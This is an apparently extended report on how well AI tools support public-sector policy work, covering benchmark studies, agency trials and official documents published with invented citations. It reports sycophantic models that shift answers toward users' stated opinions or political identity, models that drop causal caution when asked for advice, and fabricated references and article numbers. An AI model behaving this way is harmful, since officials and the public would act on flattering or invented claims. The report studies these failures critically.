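The researcher using AI finished a first draft of the review in 36% less time than the researcher working without it. But officials judged the AI-assisted draft to be weaker, and the extra revisions reduced the overall time saved to 23%. Egan and colleagues rated the finished reviews as similar in quality, but warned that the tools still made occasional strange errors, so people had to check their output.

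The two reviews had only 4 studies in common. Another 16 appeared only in the human review and 18 only in the AI-assisted one. This is not clear evidence against the AI-assisted review, because nobody knows how many studies two researchers without AI would have shared. Part of the difference came from the search tools, since the same search on Google Scholar and Elicit gave first pages of results with no papers in common.

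Each review named six ways in which technology affects growth, and Egan and colleagues counted four of the six as similar in theme. Some of these matches are loose. On cost, for example, the human review said larger firms can better absorb the high price of new technology, while the AI-assisted review said new technology can lower fixed costs and help smaller firms enter a market. Both may be true, but they would lead a minister to think about different problems.

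Each review had a single writer, so any difference between the reviews could come from the writers instead of the tools. The topic could also affect the result, since a question with a small, well-indexed literature might have produced nearly identical lists. Egan and colleagues call their work a case study and say its results don't generalise. It measured speed and agreement, and neither review can be treated as the correct answer for judging the other.

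A pilot for the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office covered more documents but assessed them less strictly. The office's Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy programme (K4DD) gives officials quick research summaries, and most of those in the pilot were based on six days of desk research. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten researchers used AI on 19 of these summaries between October 2024 and April 2025. They tried a chat tool that ran on models such as GPT-4, a research assistant and a program for systematic reviews. The paper doesn't name the tools.

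Of the researchers' comments on the tools' speed, 44% were positive, 6% were negative and the rest were mixed. Of their comments on quality, 22% were positive and 28% were negative. The tools helped most with getting to know a subject and clarifying the question, and less with judging sources or writing. *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (2026), the programme's own summary, says the tools' contribution is currently limited, especially on complex questions.

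These were the opinions of the people using the tools. Nobody marked the finished reviews blind to how they were produced, or compared them with reviews of the same questions done without AI. "Currently" also refers to tools from early 2025, and Avis and colleagues cite an example of how quickly such findings become outdated. In 2023, Haman and Školník found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT suggested for a literature review didn't exist, and they advised against using it. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it.

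### Claims checked against policy reports

RAND, an American policy research institute, has tested whether AI systems can check a claim against the report it supposedly came from, a skill that any AI advisor needs. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote claims about published reports with some help from AI, whose drafts needed a lot of correction. They sorted the claims into six categories of truthfulness instead of just true and false, so the test could also cover unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

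Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 54%. That is well above the 17% expected from guessing if the six categories were equally common, but it is poor for a task in which the answer is in the document. Confusing two neighbouring categories presumably counted as an error just as a complete misreading did, so these scores don't mean that the systems would pass half of all false claims as true. RAND's summary doesn't name the systems, but it calls them baseline configurations and suggests testing newer reasoning models, so they were probably not the strongest available when the report came out in April 2026.

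The key is also limited to recording whether a claim is faithful to a report, so a claim that repeats the report's mistake still counts as faithful.

### Policy results that people don't expect

Checking an AI's claims about the world requires questions that research has already settled, or nearly settled. For a test in spring 2026, *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) used 40 policies whose effects peer-reviewed studies had estimated with a credible method, such as a randomised experiment. Each study had to show clearly whether the policy had raised an outcome, lowered it or left it unchanged. Some of the results were obvious, but others were surprising. One surprising result was that more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began to fine them for it, apparently because they now felt they were paying to be late, not breaking an obligation.

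Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts. Fourteen were yes-or-no questions, and the models got nearly all of those right. The other 26 had three possible answers (the outcome rose, fell or didn't change), so random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | 26 three-way questions | The 8 of these with surprising answers | All 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
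| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

On the three-way questions, the models were right 68% of the time when the result was obvious and 69% when it was surprising, so the raw scores don't support the paper's conclusion that fit with intuition matters most for accuracy. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 84% on the surprising questions and about 97% on the rest, though the second figure is worked back from the published averages. Step-by-step reasoning does seem to help less when the true answer is surprising, which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

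The prompt affected accuracy more than surprise did. On the three-way questions, the models were right 72% of the time when asked plainly and 94% when asked for structured reasoning. Telling them that they were experienced econometricians, a common piece of prompting advice, reduced accuracy to 53%, mostly because they too often answered that nothing had changed. The worst prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect, and accuracy fell to 34%, about the same as guessing. An official who pastes the department's existing view above a question may influence the answer in a similar way.

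Some of the models' errors may be disagreements with the answer key. The models did worst, at 38%, on whether laws that let people carry concealed handguns increase violent crime, which researchers still dispute. The test scored only the direction of an effect, so a model that correctly answered that free bus travel raised attendance would get full marks whether it would have estimated the rise at one point or ten.

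### Caution that depends on the question

Sometimes the right answer is that the evidence can't support a conclusion. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) uses six such scenarios about companies adopting AI. Each was designed with a flaw that ruled out a causal claim, so the correct answer was known in advance. In one, firms that used AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

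Each model received the same figures with two different requests, one for an academic examination of the causal relationship and one for advice that managers could use at a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as reverse causation or the lack of a comparison group. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses. Okumura also scored 50 of Claude's own answers to the management request without seeing Claude's scores, and agreed with 90% of them. In a separate run, the models gave management advice and then received a follow-up request: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

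| Model | Cautious when asked about causation | Cautious when asked for management advice | Cautious after the extra line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the cautious responses in the middle column came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user had mostly decided and wanted a recommendation or a way to explain the decision, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious.

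Okumura thinks that training models to be helpful suppresses caution they are capable of. The experiment can't quite establish that, because the academic request and the extra line both mentioned causation, while the management request did not. A simpler explanation is that models discuss causation when someone asks about it. Under either explanation, an office that asks for a slide on the benefits of free bus travel probably won't be told that the attendance figures lack a comparison group, even if the model could have explained this.

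An agency could easily add the extra line to every request, but the line, like a warning to readers, also needs to be tested on sound claims. None of the six scenarios contained good causal evidence, so a model that raised doubts about everything would have scored 100%.

### When the official text is the key

Researchers can easily mark AI answers by their similarity to official documents because governments publish so many. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the explanatory memorandum that would accompany each. Another model scored how close the results were to the real memoranda. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.

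A memorandum of this kind makes the case for a bill, so a model scores better for reproducing a weak official argument than for pointing out the weakness. Closeness also doesn't guarantee correct details. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average for closeness but sometimes made up article numbers or gave wrong dates.

*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asks models questions about Chinese and English-language policy documents and scores each answer both for similarity to a reference text and for accuracy. Across the eleven models tested, the correlation between the two scores works out at about −0.15, so similarity was practically no guide to accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity, 0.71, and the lowest accuracy, 0.40. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, 0.77, with a similarity of 0.65. The accuracy score itself came from a model that compared answers with the official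 text, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Advice that follows the asker

All of these scores could change if the prompt revealed what the user hoped to hear. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on about 42,600 factual questions with short, undisputed answers. They asked each question with no user opinion, with a correct one and with a wrong one, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways. All 14 models became less accurate when the user was wrong and more accurate when the user was right. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better but were no better at correcting their own mistakes.

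Claims of expertise or authority made little difference in this test. Confidence mattered more, and the most damaging wording was "we think", which cut average accuracy from about 57% to 28% when the opinion was wrong. That drop may overstate the risk for government, where officials write "we think" by habit, because the full prompt also asked what "we" think the answer is. A model could reasonably take that as a request to repeat the opinion it had just read. The next most damaging wording, which credited the wrong answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points and is probably a better guide. All 14 models tested were open models that anyone can download, some very small, so the figures may not apply to the commercial models that governments mostly use.

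Policy questions seldom have undisputed answers, which makes it easier for a model to adjust its answer to suit the user. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 dilemmas on American policy, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. Thirteen models commented on the news items after receiving a description of the user's political type, the user's opinion, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of them also among the thirteen, rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Since the news item stayed the same, any change in the rating came from what the model had learned about the user.

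Users' opinions and identities both moved the models' positions, but a model that was sensitive to opinions wasn't necessarily sensitive to identity. An agency that tests only whether a model agrees with a stated preference could therefore miss one that responds to the name of the minister's party, as may have happened in AlgorithmWatch's two emails. Opinions and identity together generally had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Giving the model a political character of its own changed its starting position but did little to stop it from following the user. The experiment may have encouraged this, because its instructions said that the analysis was for a user with the background described.

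This evidence doesn't prove that such advice makes decisions worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model measurably flattered people, yet talking to it made their choices less polarised on average and more accurate where there was a correct answer. It also made people more confident in their choices, which is welcome only if the choices are good. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the depolarising effect. The useful information in the advice seems to have outweighed the flattery, but the researchers warn that the opposite could happen on subjects tied to people's identity or ego, which surely include a minister's flagship policy.

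### Asking the same question again

An official usually asks an AI advisor a question only once, so it matters whether a second try or slightly different wording would have produced another answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all four versions. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

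These rates don't apply directly to policy papers. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved looking at images, such as counting mugs without steam. Extra reasoning also helped much more on text than on images. But small error rates still add up over a whole paper. If a model is right on 97% of individual claims and its errors are independent, a paper with 20 claims has a 54% chance of containing no error (0.97 to the power of 20).

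If an official asks a model the same question five times and gets two different answers, the inconsistency is a warning to check them. But on the policy questions in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so consistency was little evidence that an answer was right. Taking the most common of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%.

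*Humanity's First Exam* covers models on sale in late 2026, but the policy tests used models from the first half of the year or earlier. Current models may well do better on all of these tasks. GPT-5.2 already scored 94% on the three-way questions, so harder questions would be needed to tell newer models apart.

### What an answer key leaves out

In every test with an answer key, someone else chose the question. A model that picks between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change" has no chance to suggest a different policy or to overlook one, so it could get full marks and still write the bus paper that never mentions running the existing buses more often. Adding questions doesn't solve this. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 21,000 cases on American and Chinese policy, but these test how well models understand policy material, and a model can understand every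 option it is given without noticing that one is missing.

Local feasibility is just as hard to put in an answer key. Published research may show that free travel raised attendance in another city, but not whether this city can hire enough drivers by September or whether its bus operator will reopen the contract. The Romanian test gives a hint of what models do when they lack such knowledge. The models did well on standard bills, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but for bills that arose from unusual local politics, they gave plausible reasons with no basis in fact. A reader in another ministry might not know the politics well enough to notice.

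The 40 policy findings came from studies published between 1990 and 2020, so the models may have been trained on the results. Asking for a forecast of next year's bus costs avoids this problem, but nobody can check the forecast until the accounts close, and by then the agency may have switched to another model. Only about half a year separated the test of GPT-5.2 on those findings from the paper that tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

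## Trials of AI tools inside public agencies

A model can do well on a test and still make little difference in an office, where staff edit its drafts, ignore some of them and spend time checking the rest. Trials inside agencies can measure the combined effect of the model and the way staff use it. Most trials have measured this by asking the users, who are generally pleased. The few that also had someone else judge the work have had much more mixed results.

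### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Colorado's labour department pays unemployment benefit to people who lost or left their jobs through no fault of their own. If the claimant and the former employer disagree about what happened, an official called an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had designed with the department to help write these questions. One language model read the claim and suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picked topics or typed instructions, a second model drafted the questions, and the adjudicator edited them. Both models were small and open, because claimants' data could not leave the department's secure system.

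Eight adjudicators worked on a sample of 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. They used the tool in alternate weeks so the researchers could compare each adjudicator's work with and without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the department's quality team and senior management then judged which of two drafts for the same claim would be better to send, without knowing who or what had written them. They made 1,598 comparisons, some of which included the model's unedited drafts or the questions the department had sent when it first handled the claim.

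All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved them time. On average it saved 4 seconds per draft, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). They finished some easy claims faster, but on complex ones they spent the time gained on editing. Extra revision also reduced the time saved in the British comparison of two evidence reviews. The adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool (4.3 on average, up from 3.8), but the reviewers did not clearly prefer the result.

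| Drafts compared | Number of comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool / adjudicator alone | 750 | Neither (p = 0.37) |
| Adjudicator with the tool / model's unedited draft | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool (p < 0.001) |
| Model's unedited draft / questions originally sent | 90 | Model, by 54% to 31% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone / questions originally sent | 105 | Adjudicator, by 56% to 26% (p = 0.001) |

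A department that had only surveyed its staff and compared the model with old files would probably have bought the tool. It would have missed that adjudicators working without AI during the trial also beat the old questions, by at least as much as the model did (last row of the table).

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The adjudicators in the trial, whom the department had selected, may have been more expert than those who handled the original claims. They also worked in unusually good conditions, with no backlog and with all the information about a claim on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (a Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these explanations. If the participants were unusually skilled, the tool might help ordinary staff more. If the conditions were unusually good, it might help most when there is a backlog. If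 people were simply trying harder, the quality of unaided work would fall again after the trial, but adjudicators might also edit the model's drafts less carefully.

The researchers also suggest that the model alone performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. That seems too generous, because the reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's, and the adjudicators' edits clearly improved the model's drafts. Even the model's lead over the old questions is based on only 90 comparisons and could be due to chance.

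The tool seemed to help two of the adjudicators, who said it often found topics they would have missed. With the tool they asked 1.1 more questions on average, and the reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Their unaided drafts had been clearly worse than their colleagues', and with the tool the gap disappeared. If this held more widely, a claimant's chances would depend less on which adjudicator got the case. But the p-value (below 0.001) comes from 96 comparisons of drafts by the same two people, so it is weak evidence that other adjudicators would benefit. The researchers also grouped these two together based on what they said after using the tool. Still, a specific question about missed topics was more informative than a general one about usefulness, which everybody answered in much the same way.

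Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it. They therefore edited most of the drafts, but an adjudicator could reword three questions without noticing that a fourth was missing. Nobody had recorded which drafts contained mistakes, so the trial did not measure how often adjudicators caught them.

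### What carries over from casework

This was casework, in which officials apply settled rules to one person's circumstances, and the tool wrote questions, not recommendations. The figures of 4 seconds and half a question therefore do not show what a current model would do for a policy team. Adjudicators also tend to find out when a set of questions is weak, because the answers come back incomplete and they have to write again, whereas officials may never learn that a policy paper left out the best option.

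The problem with the historical baseline applies almost unchanged to trials inside agencies. A ministry that compared new AI-assisted papers with papers from its archive would be comparing work done for a trial with work done to a deadline, possibly by different people. To learn what the AI had added, the ministry would need colleagues to write on the same questions in the same weeks without AI.

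The side-by-side comparison may be even more useful for policy advice than for casework. A reviewer who sees four sets of questions about one claim can spot a topic that only one set covers, and a reviewer with four papers on free bus travel might notice that only one considers running the existing buses more often. But similar cases are harder to find in policy work. Colorado could sample from more than 94,000, while a policy team may write about bus fares once in five years.

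The trial also didn't follow the claims to a decision, so nobody knows whether better questions led to fewer errors or appeals. A similar trial of policy advice would have the same gap if it stopped once reviewers chose the paper they preferred.

### Two tasks at the Central Bank of Ireland

An experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland used tasks closer to an analyst's work. In *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report on 143 of the bank's staff, who chose one of two tasks and were then randomly assigned to work with or without a tool that ran on GPT-4o. One group answered twelve questions about an insurer's solvency report, on matters such as the insurer's outsourcing arrangements, and two experts scored each answer from 0 to 4. The other group extracted or calculated 40 figures from an insurer's regulatory data, and each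 figure was marked right or wrong. The graders didn't know who had used AI.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents task: average score (0 to 4) | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents task: self-reported time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data task: correct figures out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data task: self-reported time | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

AI raised quality by 17% on the documents task and lowered it by 12% on the data task, a split similar to the one between the consultants' two tasks. Some people in the data group left a key word out of their request. For example, they asked for the insurer's capital requirement when the question was about the ratio, so they got an answer to the wrong question. Many data specialists had also chosen this task and hardly needed help, which explains why the tool had little to add but not why it made the answers worse.

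The gain on the documents task partly reflects how the experts marked it. The scoring guide gave more points for detail, even when the question asked for a "succinct description". One question asked whether the board's roles and responsibilities were clearly identified. A quarter of the people without AI answered with little more than yes or no, which could score at most 1 point out of 4. Almost nobody with AI answered that way. The average score on that question was 1.14 without AI and 2.56 with it. Leaving the question out would reduce the overall gain from 17% to about 11%. Some of the longer answers were no doubt more useful, but a bare "yes" may have been correct.

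AI users did worse when they had to combine information from different parts of the report. They scored 1.1 on describing the insurer's business model, compared with 1.93 for people without AI. The same problem could affect policy work, where officials often need to connect a figure in one chapter with a caveat in another.

The two tasks differed both in what people had to do and in how they were marked, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the split in results. Among AI users who answered a follow-up survey, 66% called the tool effective or very effective, but this doesn't help explain the split because the figure combines both tasks, and the tool had made people less accurate on one of them. A third of these respondents said they had used the tool's responses directly as their final answers.

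### Three evaluations of one product

Three British evaluations tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, in overlapping trials that began in autumn 2024. Copilot has since changed, so its performance then is weak evidence about current models. But because all three evaluations tested the same product, comparing them shows clearly how much a result can depend on the measure.

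The best-known result comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The figure is based on users' own estimates, not measured times. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users picked a range for their daily saving, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. The trial had no comparison group, and almost two-thirds of licence holders did not answer. If those people had saved nothing, which is an extreme assumption, the average would have been about 9 minutes.

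The same survey found that 82% of users would not want to go back to working without Copilot. Some policy teams were less enthusiastic because Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources containing contrasting opinions. These difficulties are directly relevant to policy advice, but the 26-minute average does not show them.

The Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), asked 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week and analysed 300 of the diaries. Of these users, 72% were satisfied and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Users estimated that Copilot saved 2 hours each time they used it for data analysis. The saving fell to 0.6 hours when the evaluators counted time as lost if people hadn't used the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

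The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time saved according to diaries | Accuracy with / without Copilot (1 to 5) | Observed time with / without Copilot (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 0.6 hours | 1.5 / 2.7 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Making slides | None | 1.5 / 5 | 10:47 / 18:30 |
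| Summarising reports | 0.8 hours | 4 / 2.5 | 12:37 / 41:34 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 4.3 / 4 | 7:30 / 7:43 |

Both the diaries and the observed sessions indicate that Copilot helped with summaries, but they conflict on data analysis. Observed users were slower and less accurate with Copilot, while diary keepers were satisfied with it in at least 74% of such tasks. Observed users made slides more quickly with Copilot, but the slides were much less accurate. The evaluation nevertheless concludes that the observed tasks followed similar trends to the diaries, which suggested that bias had only a small effect on the reported time savings. The observed groups had only two or three people each, too few to settle whether the effect of bias was small or whether Copilot was bad at Excel, so the department needed a larger version of the sessions.

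In the diaries, 22% of users said they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43% said they had not. The 43% includes people who received no false information and people who received some and believed it, and a survey can't be used to separate the two groups. If a department's staff became less careful, the share reporting no false information could rise, which would look like an improvement.

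*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports a Department for Work and Pensions survey of 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it. About 90% of users said it saved them time. To estimate how much, the evaluators compared how long the two groups reported spending on eight routine tasks. The difference was 10 minutes a day before any adjustment, 11 after adjusting for grade, age, type of job and similar characteristics, and 19 after also adjusting for interest in AI.

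The department prefers the higher figure, arguing that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks without Copilot. That is possible, but licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the survey asked about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months. The estimate almost doubles when the evaluators adjust for this remembered interest, so it could also change a lot if they could adjust for something they hadn't measured, such as motivation.

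The meaning of the 19-minute figure is also unclear. The evaluation reports it as a daily saving, but it matches the average of the separate estimates for the eight tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes. The eight estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users thought they were saving an hour or more.

The evaluation's statement that "quality of work improved" needs the most cautious reading, because it relies on users' opinions and nobody read the work itself. Of the users, 73% thought their work had improved, and on a seven-point scale users were 0.49 points more satisfied with the quality of their work than non-users were with theirs. The comparison group makes it more credible that users felt better about what they produced, but a user who had passed on a confidently stated mistake might feel just as satisfied.

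### A dispute about robust evidence

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI and data, criticised the evidence for public sector AI productivity claims in a briefing in May 2026. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports that the institute warned that a single productivity estimate can influence decisions to spend billions and commit the government to a technology for years. According to the briefing, most studies count time or money saved and don't examine whether services improve. The institute also objects to industry involvement in research, selective use of positive findings and a lack of studies that follow AI use over time. It wants researchers to report ranges instead of single figures and to track error rates and service quality.

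These criticisms apply more to how people use the Copilot figures than to the evaluations themselves, which disclose many of their limits. The Government Digital Service cautions that its savings are self-reported and should be read alongside other research. The Department for Business and Trade says it found no robust evidence that time savings were raising productivity, and that it had collected little data on the question. Such caveats are easily lost when people repeat the figures. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), an article from the institute about the same research, gives one reason why such figures are welcome: British productivity has been stubbornly low for at least two decades.

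Markson's article includes no reply from the government. The nearest thing to a defence is an earlier statement, UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), in which a minister told MPs in June 2025 that the cross-government experiment had used a "robust methodology". The trial was large, and its surveys are reasonable evidence that staff liked Copilot but weak evidence of how much time it saved. The surveys also contain no independent measure of the quality of anyone's work.

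### Designs that separate satisfaction from quality

User satisfaction is still worth measuring, because staff won't keep using a tool they dislike. A survey can also find groups who benefit more than most, such as the neurodivergent staff at the Department for Business and Trade, who were especially positive about Copilot. But a survey of users can't show whether their work improved, however many people answer it. Adding a comparison group doesn't solve this if its members also rate themselves.

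A trial can separate users' satisfaction from the quality of their work only if someone else judges the work without knowing how it was produced. It also needs a comparison group of similar people doing the same tasks over the same period without AI, preferably assigned at random. The Colorado and Irish trials met all these conditions. The observed tasks at the Department for Business and Trade were marked blind, but they involved far too few people and no random assignment.

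Blind reviewers can still be persuaded by a wrong answer, as the consultants' graders were. Colorado's reviewers knew their field well, but they also chose the draft they preferred, with no record of what the questions about each claim should have uncovered. Of the tasks in these trials, the Irish data task came closest to having an answer key, and staff who used AI did worse on it.

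## Official documents published with invented or misread sources

Staff in a trial know that their work will be checked, but in ordinary use the first person to check an official document's sources may be an outsider who reads it after publication. This happened in 2025 and 2026 with a review of Australia's welfare system, a draft policy that South Africa's Cabinet had approved, and funding notices from the US health department, all of which cited research that apparently doesn't exist. The people responsible disagreed widely about how much this mattered.

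### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that suspends or cancels benefits when job seekers don't meet their obligations. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the IT behind it worked as intended. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cost about A$440,000.

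The department looked at the footnotes before it accepted the report. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* include a list of twelve "formatting issues" that an official sent to Deloitte on 1 July. Nine were about broken links, three of which led to a "page not found" error. Someone had evidently tested the links, but this would not have caught the invented books and articles in the published report, which had no links.

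Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found the errors in Deloitte's report because he knew the field. He had never heard of a book that the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He said that either AI had made it up or it was "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report cited the book six times, with a different page range each time. It also attributed a made-up quotation to a Federal Court judge, whose name it misspelt, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. The case number belonged to an unrelated migration case.

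Deloitte admitted its use of AI in stages. In a letter included in a second release, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, the department says it had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and it accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* identifies the tools as ChatGPT and MyAssist. It also reports that Deloitte told Australia's finance department that DEWR knew AI was the cause, then withdrew the claim ten days later. The corrected report mentions only the approved tool, so its readers can't tell which use of AI led to the false citations.

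Deloitte repaid about A$98,000. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that officials also began reviewing the firm's place on the government's list of approved suppliers. The department published a corrected report in October 2025. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced that version with another in February 2026.

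After the errors became public, the department checked the footnotes and found more than a dozen that cited works it couldn't locate. Some of these works may be real, since old fact sheets and speeches can disappear from the web. The check was also inconsistent. Five footnotes cited an ombudsman's report under the wrong number, but the department flagged only three. It also passed a footnote whose web address ended in a jumble of repeated fragments, probably left over from a chatbot's answer. The spreadsheet for the check had columns for notes, links and Deloitte's replacements, but none for whether a source supported the sentence that cited it.

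Deloitte faced similar allegations in Canada over a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes the plan's errors as potentially AI-generated. The province's accounting regulator couldn't investigate because none of its members had worked on the plan, according to FIPA's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. A government that hires an accounting firm for policy advice may therefore not get the professional oversight it would expect from the firm's name.

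### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's draft policy was meant to lead to the country's first formal framework for regulating AI. African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026) gives two dates for Cabinet's approval, 25 March and 1 April 2026. The communications department published the draft on 10 April and invited comments until 10 June.

The news site News24 found that some of the academic sources in South Africa's draft AI policy were fictitious. The department investigated and confirmed the finding, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication. At least 10% of the academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026).

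Malatsi called unverified AI citations the "most plausible explanation" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). This inference is probably right, but it is weaker than Deloitte's statement, which named the tools and the tasks. Malatsi also said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the credibility of the whole draft.

The public consultation served one of its purposes, which is to find mistakes, but only after Cabinet had approved the document. Reporters found them, rather than experts commenting on the policy. Anyone who had begun a detailed response to the draft had wasted their time.

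### The ruling on teen pregnancy grants

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. In June 2026, it issued notices setting new conditions for these grants, including a requirement to promote "body literacy", which HHS described as an understanding of how the body works in a state of health. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the new policy and explained his reasons in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026).

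Cooper's 61-page opinion addresses the citations in one sentence and a quotation from a sworn statement. He wrote that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims attached to them. The sworn statement, by Kate Talmor, covers seven articles, five of which could not be found as cited. Two of those five seemed wholly invented, and the other three resembled real articles in different journals. Talmor was one of the plaintiffs' lawyers and so had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with library access can check her account.

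Cooper wrote that such citations are "a hallmark" of AI, but he did not find that HHS had used it. The legal question was whether HHS had acted reasonably and explained itself, and the answer did not depend on whether it had used AI. The ruling was also preliminary. Government lawyers had told the court that they couldn't fully discuss the merits at such short notice, so Cooper was working largely from one side's evidence. Education Week (2026) reports that HHS did not immediately comment on the ruling and that its lawyers had called the lawsuit premature.

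Cooper would probably have blocked the policy even if all seven citations had been sound. He also objected that the notices left key terms undefined, offered no evidence for requiring abstinence teaching everywhere, and departed from earlier policy without acknowledging it.

Some of the coverage cited real sources but claimed much more than they support. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes an instruction that the court did not give. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) takes studies that only "appear" to be missing and reports a finding that HHS had built its policy on citations that don't exist.

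According to Crosscheck, one of the three articles that appeared in other journals was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Another reviewed family planning methods, and HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. If this account is right, correcting the journal names would have produced citations that passed a basic check but still didn't support the policy.

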